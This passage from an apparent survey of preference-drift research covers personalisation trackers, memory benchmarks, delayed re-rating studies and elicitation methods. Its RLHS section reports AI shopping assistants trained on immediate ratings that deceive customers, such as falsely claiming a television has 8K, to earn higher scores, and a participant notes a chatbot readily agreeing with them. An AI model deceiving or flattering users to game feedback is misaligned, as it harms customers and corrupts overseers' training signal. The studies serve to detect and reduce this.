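Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, describe a user who starts to want longer answers but still likes the same level of formality. Uniform discounting would make a system relearn both. Their system picks one response at a time, receives a rating for that response only, and keeps a matrix, *A*<sup>−1</sup>, of how uncertain it is about each combination of features. If a rating *r* differs from the prediction *r̂* by more than the recent average error for that user, the system becomes less certain about the features involved:

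$$A^{-1} \leftarrow A^{-1} + \eta\,(r-\hat r)^2\, g g^{\top}$$

Here *g* describes the user and the response, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The system then tries more responses with those features, but its confidence about formality stays mostly the same.

In a test on PRISM ratings, with 1,500 users and 21 language models, some users' preferences were artificially changed. The method beat sliding windows and discounting by 3 to 10 points. It also scored 4 points higher than a system that always picked the response with the highest predicted rating, and matched that system when preferences were stable. However, the method makes its adjustment in about 40% of interactions, so many of the adjustments must be reactions to noise. The latest error makes up 70% of the average that sets the threshold, and the error on an ordinary rating will often exceed that threshold.

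*SPRInG* (2026) applies a similar idea to the language model itself. It compares how well the model predicts an interaction with and without a small set of parameters fitted to that user, and retrains those parameters only on interactions that look new. It also stores examples that remain hard to predict. *RAIE* (2026) points out that retraining everything can erase stable preferences the model has already learned. Full retraining also takes a lot of computation when the recommender is a large language model. Even partial retraining takes some computation, which *WASP* (2026) lists as a drawback of several current methods, including non-stationary DPO.

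### Holding several hypotheses about a user

In the worked example, the discounted estimate of 41% describes neither the old preference nor the new one. A system could instead keep both possibilities open until later choices favour one of them. *HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) does this with five hypotheses written in ordinary language, for example that the user likes concise implementation details or prefers cautious wording. Each hypothesis has a weight, and the five weights add up to 1.

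When the user picks one of several responses, a language model scores each response as if the first hypothesis were true, then does the same for the others. A Bradley–Terry formula turns each set of scores into the probability of the choice the user made. The system multiplies each hypothesis's weight by that probability and rescales the results:

$$w_t^{(k)} \propto w_{t-1}^{(k)}\, \hat P\big(a_t \mid x_t, C_t, h^{(k)}\big)$$

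Here *h*<sup>(*k*)</sup> is hypothesis *k*, *x<sub>t</sub>* is the user's message, *C<sub>t</sub>* is the set of responses on offer and *a<sub>t</sub>* is the one the user chose. Suppose all five hypotheses start with a weight of 20%, and the user's choice has a probability of 70%, 50%, 40%, 20% and 20% under them, respectively. Their new weights are 35%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 10%. If the next choice has a probability of 20% under the first hypothesis and 70% under the second, the second will have 2.5 times the weight of the first. The first keeps some weight in case that choice was a one-off.

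This rule does not discount old choices, so the system handles outdated preferences by revising or replacing hypotheses that no longer fit. When two hypotheses become nearly identical, it merges them and writes a new one about a different aspect of the user's preferences. It also skips turns without useful evidence, such as greetings. In PRISM it skipped 49% of turns, which fits Ghafouri and colleagues' view that ratings of greetings reveal little.

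The five hypotheses serve as short-term memory for one conversation. A separate long-term memory stores hypotheses by topic, and a new conversation starts by retrieving the five that best match the user's first message. At the end, the system updates a hypothesis's long-term weight *p* using its final short-term weight *w*:

$$p' = (1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha\, w, \qquad \alpha = \big(1-e^{-m}\big)\sqrt{1-H}$$

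Here *m* is the number of informative turns and *H* measures how evenly the weights are spread, from 0 if one hypothesis has all the weight to 1 if all five are equal. This is a form of discounting whose rate depends on the evidence. After five informative turns, the weights in the example (35% down to 10%) would give an α of 0.26. If one hypothesis had reached 80% and the others 5% each, α would be 0.71, and the old long-term weight would make up 29% of the new one. Further turns soon make little difference, since three bring the first factor to 0.95. A short conversation with a clear result can therefore outweigh months of earlier ones on the same topic.

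Shen and colleagues tested the system on 50 users from PRISM and 50 simulated users from PersonaMem-v2, an earlier version of the PersonaMem benchmark. They measured how often each method predicted the user's choice after the first 20 turns. All the methods below used GPT-5.

| Method | PRISM | PersonaMem-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| HyperTrace | 61.4% | 37.7% |
| Running summary of preferences | 54.4% | 30.4% |
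| Five latest turns as examples | 51.6% | 29.2% |
| Five most similar past turns as examples | 46.9% | 27.9% |

Accuracy on PRISM fell to 54.9% without the long-term memory and to 50.5% when the system no longer skipped uninformative turns. But 41 of the 50 PRISM users moved to a new conversation between turns 18 and 22, so the results mainly show how well the system carries preferences from one conversation to the next. They don't show whether it detects a lasting change in a user's preferences.

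The system also depends on users choosing between responses, which people rarely do in ordinary chats. But withholding 80% of these choices reduced the accuracy of a version that uses less compute only from 58.8% to 55.7%.

### Remembering a preference that no longer holds

Many assistants personalise their answers through memory instead of training. They store notes about the user, retrieve the ones that seem relevant and add them to the prompt. A note can be out of date by the time the assistant uses it. In *PersonaMem-v3*'s test of short-term preferences that had expired, the memory system Mem0, combined with retrieval, used the outdated preference 51.4% of the time.

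Li and colleagues collected their human data for HorizonBench, a benchmark that tests this problem with 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversations. Some of the users' preferences change after a life event, which the user mentions without stating the new preference. In September, one user, a restaurant owner, likes comforting stories when she needs support. By December, after a fire at her restaurant and a heritage award, she prefers step-by-step plans. When she asks for a "confidence jolt" before a radio debate, the correct answer is a three-step plan, and one of the four wrong answers is a story.

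Li and colleagues tested 25 models:

| Company | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 52.8%, 3.7 Sonnet 47.8%, Opus 4 45.1%, Sonnet 4.5 34.0%, 3.5 Haiku 32.5%, Sonnet 4 32.2%, 3.5 Sonnet 29.8%, Haiku 4.5 23.0% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro 41.2%, 3 Pro 40.9%, 3 Flash 25.8%, 2.0 Flash 24.7%, 2.5 Pro 22.8%, 2.0 Flash-Lite 20.9%, 2.5 Flash-Lite 19.5%, 2.5 Flash 15.7%, 3.1 Flash-Lite 15.1% |
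| OpenAI | GPT-4o 24.6%, GPT-4.1 19.5%, o3 16.5%, o1 16.0%, o4-mini 15.3%, o3-mini 14.9%, GPT-5 13.5%, GPT-5 mini 12.5% |

Random guessing would score 20%. Ten models scored lower, partly because the researchers kept only questions that were answered wrongly in all five of a separate set of test runs without the conversation history. That filter removed over 90% of the candidate questions, including many whose answer a model could guess from the options alone.

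If wrong answers were spread evenly, 25% of them would be the outdated preference. The average was 29.2%, and all 25 models exceeded 25%. But almost all of this excess comes from the 981 questions whose conversations were written by OpenAI's o3, where the rate was 38.2%. The rate was 25.7% for those written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% for those written by Gemini 3 Flash, which make up more than half of the total.

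Every model was less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, and the gap was similar in all three parts. The average gap, calculated before rounding, was only 2.7 points (25.1% compared with 27.9%). Most of the difficulty is therefore unrelated to change, since the models also did poorly at finding and applying preferences that had stayed the same.

A smaller experiment isolates the problem of change better. For 200 questions about changed preferences, Li and colleagues removed everything except the relevant conversations, then added one sentence in which the user stated the new preference. They used two newer models, which they did not run on the full benchmark:

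| | Full history | Relevant conversations only | With the change stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 27.0% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 63.5% | 58.0% | 69.0% |

Removing irrelevant text didn't help, so the length of the history was not the main obstacle. Stating the change raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon, but GPT-6 Astra still got about half the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Argon's 63.5% is higher than the best score on the full benchmark, but it comes from a different set of questions.

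Retrieval lowered accuracy on changed preferences. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% with the full history, 42.2% with ten turns chosen by keyword and 42.8% with the ten most recent turns. Keyword search found the conversation about the life event for only 18.5% of questions, less often than a random selection of the same size. For example, a conversation about a fire contains few of the words in a request for encouragement. Other methods that rely on recency alone may have the same problem as keeping only the most recent turns.

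*AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts from 2,500 real conversations between people and chatbots. In one of its tasks, a model receives stored memories and a new dialogue, and must keep, add or modify memories. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match with the human-verified answers. Two human annotators agreed with each other at 0.84, so the models were already fairly close to human performance. However, GPT-5.2 generated the new dialogues to call for particular updates, which may have helped its score.

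AlpsBench also found that stored memories can mislead. With GPT-4.1 mini as the underlying model, all seven memory systems were worse than the model alone at distinguishing facts about the user from details of a role-play.

### Changes that nobody mentions

A tracker that learns from choices can detect a change in preference only if the person makes a choice that reveals it. If an assistant always answers in the style a user used to like, the user may never get the chance to choose another. Trying out alternatives, as *PEARL* does, creates that chance but makes some answers worse. Without such a choice, the tracker has to rely on indirect evidence, such as a life event.

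HorizonBench tests whether models can infer a changed preference from such events. In one example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive, and after that the correct response uses direct frameworks. When Li and colleagues showed annotators the old preference and what the user said about the event, a majority picked the intended new preference for 86.7% of 60 questions. On 109 questions where the event was the only evidence of change, GPT-6 Astra scored 20.2% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 51.4%.

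The annotators' agreement shows that people share expectations about how such events change someone's preferences, but not that those expectations are true of real people, because a language model invented each event to fit a preference change that the generator had already scheduled. A model trained on this benchmark could learn the stereotype that new chief executives stop liking Socratic questions.

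The researchers' human data give little support for such confident conclusions. Even before allowing for noise, only 17.5% of real events met their definition of changing preferences. That definition also doesn't distinguish the direction of a change, so two people could react to the same promotion in opposite ways and both count as changed.

An assistant can also stereotype users in the notes it keeps about them. One simulated user in PersonaMem-v2 did not want the assistant to remember that they read classics of African literature. *HyperTrace* recorded the restriction correctly, but it also stored a guess from the same turn that the user liked discussing postcolonial literature. For the PRISM data, Shen and colleagues instruct the system not to infer preferences from demographic information, and a developer could apply a similar rule to life events.

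Ignoring events altogether would waste evidence, though. An assistant can use an event as a reason to be less sure of the old preference without assuming a particular new one. Suppose it gives the new chief executive a 17.5% chance of having switched to direct answers. It should keep using the Socratic style for now, since she probably still likes it. Then she picks a direct answer over a Socratic one, which she would do 90% of the time if she had switched and 10% of the time if she had not. The chance that she has switched rises to

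$$\frac{0.175 \times 0.9}{0.175 \times 0.9 + 0.825 \times 0.1} \approx 66\%$$

A second such choice would raise it to about 95%. If the assistant had ignored the promotion and started from a 2% chance, the first choice would have raised it to only 16%. Taking the promotion into account lets the assistant adapt sooner, but her choices determine what the assistant changes. If her choices don't show what she prefers, the assistant can ask her.

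## Asking people again, later and with reasons

The new chief executive could answer a question from the assistant in a few seconds, but her answer would depend on when it asked. On her first day, she could only guess whether direct advice would help her more than Socratic discussion. A month later, she would have acted on some of that advice. Most preference data resembles her first-day answer, because people usually rate a response before they have used it.

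### Rating an answer after using it

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, present BITE, a browser extension that collects one rating straight after a conversation and another after a related event. It works in four steps:

1. When someone uses ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, a language model checks whether the conversation fits one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework. If it does, a pop-up asks for ratings of the response on five-point scales for qualities such as relevance, accuracy and trust.
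2. The extension checks emails the person opens in Gmail for one on the same topic with similar wording, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about holidays.
3. When it finds a match, it displays the original exchange and asks the person to rate it again.
4. It asks whether the person will share their browsing history from the time between the conversation and the email. Until they agree, the record of sites, page titles and times stays in their browser.

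To match an email with a conversation, the extension divides the number of words that appear in both by the number that appear in either, and requires a result above 0.5. This rule is strict when the texts differ in length, because an email with 60 different words cannot score above 0.2 against a conversation with 300, even if the conversation contains all 60. BITE therefore probably misses many short confirmations. A match also doesn't prove that the person acted on the advice, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues treat it only as a cue to ask again.

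Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, 69% of them about homework, and collected both ratings for 71. The two ratings were 44 hours apart on average.

| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

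Most changes were for the worse, but the evidence is weaker than the counts make it seem. If every rating were independent, 29 falls in clarity and no rises would give a p-value far below 0.001. The test gives the reported 0.068 when only four people contribute and all move in the same direction. Only the result for trust is below 0.05, and it would not be significant after a standard correction for running five tests, which would require a p-value below 0.01.

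The study also had no comparison group. People may have lowered their ratings because the advice failed, because two days had passed, or because the researchers had asked them to think about it again. One participant said the repeated surveys had made them more aware of how readily the chatbot agreed with them. A larger study could separate these effects by collecting some second ratings when no related event had occurred and skipping the first rating for some conversations.

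A rating can change because a person learns more about the answer, even if their preferences stay the same. One interview participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then lowered the rating after learning that the policy had been repealed. This person had wanted correct information all along, so a developer who treated the lower rating as preference drift would wrongly conclude that the person now wanted something else.

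### Simulating the outcome before asking

When people rate an AI's response immediately, their rating depends on how they expect things to turn out, so the AI can raise its rating by making them too optimistic. People could wait to see the real consequences before rating, but that is slow, and some consequences are too harmful to allow. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which shows evaluators a simulated outcome before they give feedback.

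In simplified notation, the two kinds of feedback estimate

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

Here *s* is the state of the world, such as the features of a television, and *z* is the customer's state of mind after talking to the AI. *U* is the utility she can expect from what she does next. In the foresight value, *s* comes from her own beliefs *b*, which the conversation may have distorted. In the hindsight value, *s* comes from a simulator, *P<sup>W</sup>*, which does not use the conversation to predict the facts.

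Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and the shop has none. She gets a utility of 1 from a suitable purchase, −1 from an unsuitable one and 0 from buying nothing. If the AI falsely tells her that one model has 8K, and she is 90% sure that this is true, she expects a utility of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from buying it. If the AI had told her the truth, she would have bought nothing and got 0. An immediate rating would therefore reward the lie, but a rating given after she finds that the television lacks 8K would penalise it.

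Liang and colleagues trained small language models as shopping assistants. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, simulated the customer and the outcome and supplied the preferences, so the training used no human ratings. The researchers then tested two of the assistants on 200 people, who each received a requirement, asked about products and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the service right after deciding and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement.

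| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on decisions to return the product | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings are almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the second assistant. This study included 200 people and found large differences after the outcome, which makes it much stronger evidence than the BITE study that the timing of feedback can matter.

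However, the researchers assigned the requirements, so participants knew what counted as success and had no preferences of their own that could change. The simulator also limits what hindsight can reveal. Because the prediction doesn't depend on what the AI says, the AI has no incentive to distort it, but the prediction can still be wrong. If the simulator assumes that every delivery arrives on time, the feedback will never penalise an assistant for recommending an unreliable seller. One BITE participant described a chatbot's recipe that was confusing and produced less food than expected, and a simulator could easily omit such details.

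Both methods give people more information about an outcome, but neither shows that their later judgement should have more authority. Once her assistant had soothed her worries, Alice would also have praised it in hindsight.

### Helping people who are still learning what they like

Hindsight works best when people know what they want but misjudge whether they will get it. But someone new to an activity may have to try several options before knowing what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this situation. In an ordinary multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards and must balance trying new ones against repeating the best so far.

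The assistive version adds an AI. In each round, the person requests an option based on their experience so far, and the AI either provides it or picks another. The person receives a reward that the AI cannot observe. Each option's average reward stays fixed, so the person's requests change because they are learning, not because their tastes have changed.

Suppose an assistant plays a woman one of two playlists each morning. She enjoys playlist *A* on 60% of the mornings she hears it and playlist *B* on 80%. If she enjoys a playlist, she asks for it again the next day, and otherwise she asks for the other one. If the assistant follows her requests, she switches away from *A* after 40% of the mornings she hears it and from *B* after 20%. She never settles on *B*, and in the long run she hears *A* on a third of mornings and enjoys the playlist on about 73% of all mornings.

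Her rule makes her easy to help because the assistant can tell from each request whether she liked the last playlist. After it plays *B*, she asks for *B* the next day if she enjoyed it and for *A* if she did not. The assistant can try both playlists, count how often she enjoys each, and eventually play *B* almost every day. She then enjoys nearly 80% of her mornings.

Chan and colleagues prove that an AI paired with someone who follows this rule can do as well as the best possible learner who observes every reward directly. In their simulations of 50 rounds with four options, the pair averaged 3.5 fewer rewards than always choosing the best option would have given, while the best unassisted strategy averaged 3.2 fewer.

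How easy people are to help depends on how much their requests reveal, so those who learn better on their own are not always easier to help. Across the simulated strategies, the more the first five requests revealed about the best option, the smaller the loss with assistance (a correlation of −0.82).

An AI can make matters worse by assuming that people already know what they want. Suppose someone has a familiar lunch that they enjoy half the time and tries a new one that they would enjoy 80% of the time. If their first try is bad, which has a 20% chance of happening, they may go back to the familiar lunch for good, and an assistant that treats their requests as settled preferences will never offer the new one again. Chan and colleagues prove that an AI that always provides the most requested option can get stuck this way. In their simulations, AIs trained to help someone who already knew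 the best option reduced the rewards of four out of five kinds of learner.

The simulated people all followed simple rules, and an AI trained for one rule often harmed people who followed another. Nobody knows which rule a real user follows. In the model, experience also reveals what a person likes without changing it. But if hearing *B* every morning gives her a taste for it, the assistant is influencing what she wants as well as helping her learn.

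### Choosing the next question

Asking directly avoids some of this experimentation, but people will answer only a limited number of questions. Active learning reduces the number needed by using earlier answers to choose the next question. Suppose eight descriptions of a person's preferences are equally likely. If four predict that the person will choose *A* and four predict *B*, either answer rules out half, so three such questions are enough to find the right description. If seven of the eight make the same prediction, an average of 6.25 descriptions will remain after the first answer, rather than four.

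This saving only holds if the earlier answers stay valid. If the person changes their mind after the second question, the correct description may be one that the earlier answers ruled out. Practical methods usually make a description less likely instead of eliminating it, so they can recover, but only once new answers outweigh the old ones.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, compared active learning with random questions on simulated people who chose between two generic cases, each described by 3 to 15 numerical characteristics. One active method selected the pair closest to the point where its current model's prediction would switch from one case to the other. A Bayesian method kept a range of possible models and selected the question expected to best distinguish between them. Each simulated person answered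 up to 50 questions, and in some tests their preferences changed after 10, 20 or 30.

Both active methods were more accurate than random questions before the change. After it, their advantage depended on how complicated the decisions were. With five characteristics per case, the Bayesian method often regained its lead, and did so within 20 questions on average even when the new preferences were unrelated to the old ones. When cases had ten characteristics and the change came later, both active methods were often no better than random questions, and sometimes worse.

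The type of noise mattered too. The Bayesian method kept its advantage even with high noise when people had fixed preferences but made random errors in their answers. But active learning lost almost all its advantage when the weights people gave to the characteristics varied from question to question. It also helped less when the model didn't match how the person made choices, for instance when it added up points for each characteristic but the person followed if-then rules.

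Active learning is good for measuring stable preferences but poor for finding out whether they are stable. When it selects close calls, it picks the kind of comparison on which Boerstler and colleagues found people's answers least consistent. Repeating a question is also of little use to an algorithm that assumes fixed preferences, so the algorithm won't collect the repeated answers a developer needs to separate noise from change. A developer who uses active learning could reserve some questions for repeats and choose some others at random.

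### Asking for reasons

In their later study of kidney decisions, Keswani and colleagues concluded that choices alone could not explain why people had changed, and called for data on people's reasoning. A participant who stops considering a patient's drinking might say "I decided it wasn't fair to punish people for it" or "I was getting tired", and only the first answer would be a reason to update the model.

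Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that asks people for their reasons. In one study, 21 people taught it what they meant by "respectful" behaviour in a simple game where characters gather apples in neighbouring orchards. Each person watched several examples and said whether the main character was being respectful, and why. GPT-3.5, a language model, then guessed which features they were using and suggested others they might consider. They could revise their definition before the system asked about another example, one where its own judgment was uncertain. The model then used the whole conversation to judge new examples.

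In another study, nine people discussed whom a self-driving car should protect in an unavoidable accident. The researchers compared the system with one that used examples and written explanations but no reflective dialogue, and with small neural networks trained on 30 of each person's choices.

| | Respectful behaviour | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Explanations without dialogue | 59% | 53% |
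| Network trained on 30 of the person's choices | 59% | 79% |

(The first column gives balanced accuracy, which counts respectful and disrespectful examples equally.) The dialogue helped in both studies, but in the car study the choices alone gave much better predictions. The choices were also quicker to collect, at about seven minutes per 30, while the dialogue about cars took more than 18 minutes on average. Reasons seem more useful when people define a concept differently and each provides few examples. A newer model could probably learn more from the same conversations than GPT-3.5 did.

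Several participants revised their definitions of respect during the dialogue, after seeing unexpected examples or the system's suggestions. Blair and colleagues take this as a sign that the dialogue helped people work out what they valued. But participants labelled the test examples after the dialogue, so the system may have predicted their answers better partly because it had influenced them. Also collecting labels before the dialogue and a week after it would show how much the dialogue had changed people's standards and whether the change lasted.

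#### Are reasons more stable than choices?

There is some reason to expect people's values to be more stable than their answers. Someone may always believe that a kidney should go to the patient who will benefit most, but change their answer when asked again about two patients who would benefit almost equally. Keswani and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that people's values are generally stable even when they apply them inconsistently.

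In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) try to record values at this more general level. They define a value as a criterion for making choices that a person cares about for its own sake. In their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, a chatbot interviews people about how an AI should respond to a difficult request, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. One resulting criterion was whether the AI could help her find people with more life experience to talk to. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser in that situation, and the researchers combined the judgements into a graph.

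In a trial of the interview method with 500 Americans, 89.1% felt well represented, and participants said they left with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes the method as finding criteria that guide decisions across contexts. Such criteria could stay useful for longer than a choice between two responses. But people who felt well represented might still describe different values a month later, and they may have felt clearer because the interview helped form their values.

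People can also make up a reason after they choose. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested this with 50 people who compared AI responses. In four trials each, the researchers secretly swapped the responses and asked participants to justify the one they had rejected. Thirty-nine of the 50 missed every swap. When participants missed a swap, some gave reasons that fitted the response they had rejected, while others gave reasons that fitted their original choice. A written reason can therefore sometimes show what someone preferred when the recorded choice is wrong, but it can also make a mistaken record look deliberate.

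None of these studies directly compares the stability of people's reasons with the stability of their choices. Keswani and colleagues asked participants to describe their decision strategy, but only at the end of the fifth session. A proper test would collect both reasons and choices in every session and check how well the reasons predict the choices, because vague reasons can be stable without being informative. Someone could say "I want to be fair" in all five sessions while changing their view of which patient it would be fair to choose.

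### Training people to give the expected kind of answer

Another way to reduce the mismatch between people and models is to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a delivery game. A vehicle loses one point per move, gains one for each coin, and gains 50 points for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules and then compared short sections of different routes.

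The rules still allow different answers. Suppose a vehicle starts six moves from its destination. On one path, it makes three moves away and collects a coin, scoring −2. On the other, it makes three moves towards the destination, scoring −3. A participant who judges by partial return, the points earned during the section, would choose the first path. Regret measures how far each decision falls short of the best one available, and by that measure the second path is better. The vehicle can finish with at most 39 points after the first path, compared with 44 after the second. An algorithm that uses the wrong model of how the participant judges the paths will misinterpret the answer.

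The researchers tried three ways of making answers fit a chosen model:

- They displayed each section's partial return or regret next to it. Answers moved towards the corresponding model in both cases, though developers could not normally do this, because they would already need to know the reward function.
- They taught people to calculate one of the two quantities. This also worked for both models in the original game. When people moved to a new game, training on partial return still had an effect, but training on regret did not, perhaps because it was tiring.
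- They changed the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the question about immediate outcomes had a statistically significant effect.

Another wording, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider both the points earned and the vehicle's final position. In a version of the game with random tunnels, it instead shifted their answers significantly towards the regret model. The groups in the training and wording experiments had only nine or ten people each, so the results are weak evidence about which wording would work best elsewhere.

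Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that these interventions change only how people express their underlying reward function. This is plausible in the game, because the researchers gave everyone the same points system. It is less convincing for a question such as which reply is kinder, where people may construct their preference as they answer. Telling them to focus on immediate outcomes could then change the preference itself, so the developer would get more consistent data, but the data would partly reflect the developer's instructions.

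A closer fit also does not always produce a better reward function. Training people to use partial return made their answers fit that model better, but the reward functions learned from those answers performed worse than those learned from untrained people. The researchers could detect this because they knew the true rewards. For real preferences, a developer would need a separate check, such as whether people were still satisfied after acting on the resulting advice.

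Labelling instructions always shape answers to some extent, and this can be useful. If a hospital needs to know which treatment plan patients would choose after considering the next ten years, it will get better data by asking about those ten years than by asking "Which do you prefer?" The wording should depend on the decision the data will inform. If developers choose the wording only because it suits their algorithm, better agreement between the answers and the model is weak evidence that the system will do what people want.

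### The costs of asking again

These schemes detect different kinds of variation, and each has its own costs.

| Scheme | What it can detect | Main burden or cost | Privacy | Influence on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating again after an event | Judgements that change once people have used an answer | Days of waiting and repeated interruptions | Can involve conversations, emails and browsing | May make people more critical |
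| Hindsight simulation | Mistaken expectations about outcomes that the simulator covers | Building and checking a simulator | Needs little personal data | None on users while collecting simulated feedback |
| Assistive bandit | Learning through experience, if the AI models it correctly | Trying options that may disappoint | Needs a history of requests | Changes what people experience |
| Active learning | Uncertainty about a stable preference | Fewer questions, but more computation | Needs only the answers | May depend on the order of questions |
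| Reflective dialogue | Possible reasons for a choice or a change | 16 to 18 minutes per person in Blair and colleagues' studies | Can reveal personal beliefs and experiences | Suggestions can change people's standards |
| Training or rewording | Little by itself; comparing versions reveals effects of wording | Instruction and possible fatigue | Needs no extra personal data | Changes answers on purpose |

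Asking people the same question over several sessions is the most direct way to separate random noise from lasting change, but many people drop out. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, only 132 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed all five sessions. Those who stay may be more patient or more interested in the subject, so their answers may be more stable.

Real follow-ups are expensive too. Each BITE participant received $40 to $100, which also covered keeping a daily diary. That comes to about $4.50 to $11 for each of the 71 pairs of ratings, before software or staff costs. Lambert estimates that an ordinary human comparison costs about a dollar or more.

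The loss of privacy is harder to measure. BITE asks for permission to share browsing history only when a specific event makes it relevant. Most of the eight participants were comfortable with this, but three wanted finer control, such as approving individual web addresses. The user's consent also does not cover other people whose information appears in an email or a conversation about a relationship.

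A developer needs to follow up on only a small sample of ratings. InstructGPT's reward model used about 33,000 prompts, and following up on 2% of that number at BITE's rates would cost between $3,000 and $7,400 in payments to participants. The sample should be random because people who volunteer a second opinion are likely to have the strongest complaints. The developer could keep relying on immediate feedback for the kinds of task where later ratings rarely differed from the first ones by more than ordinary noise, and spend more on asking again where they often did.
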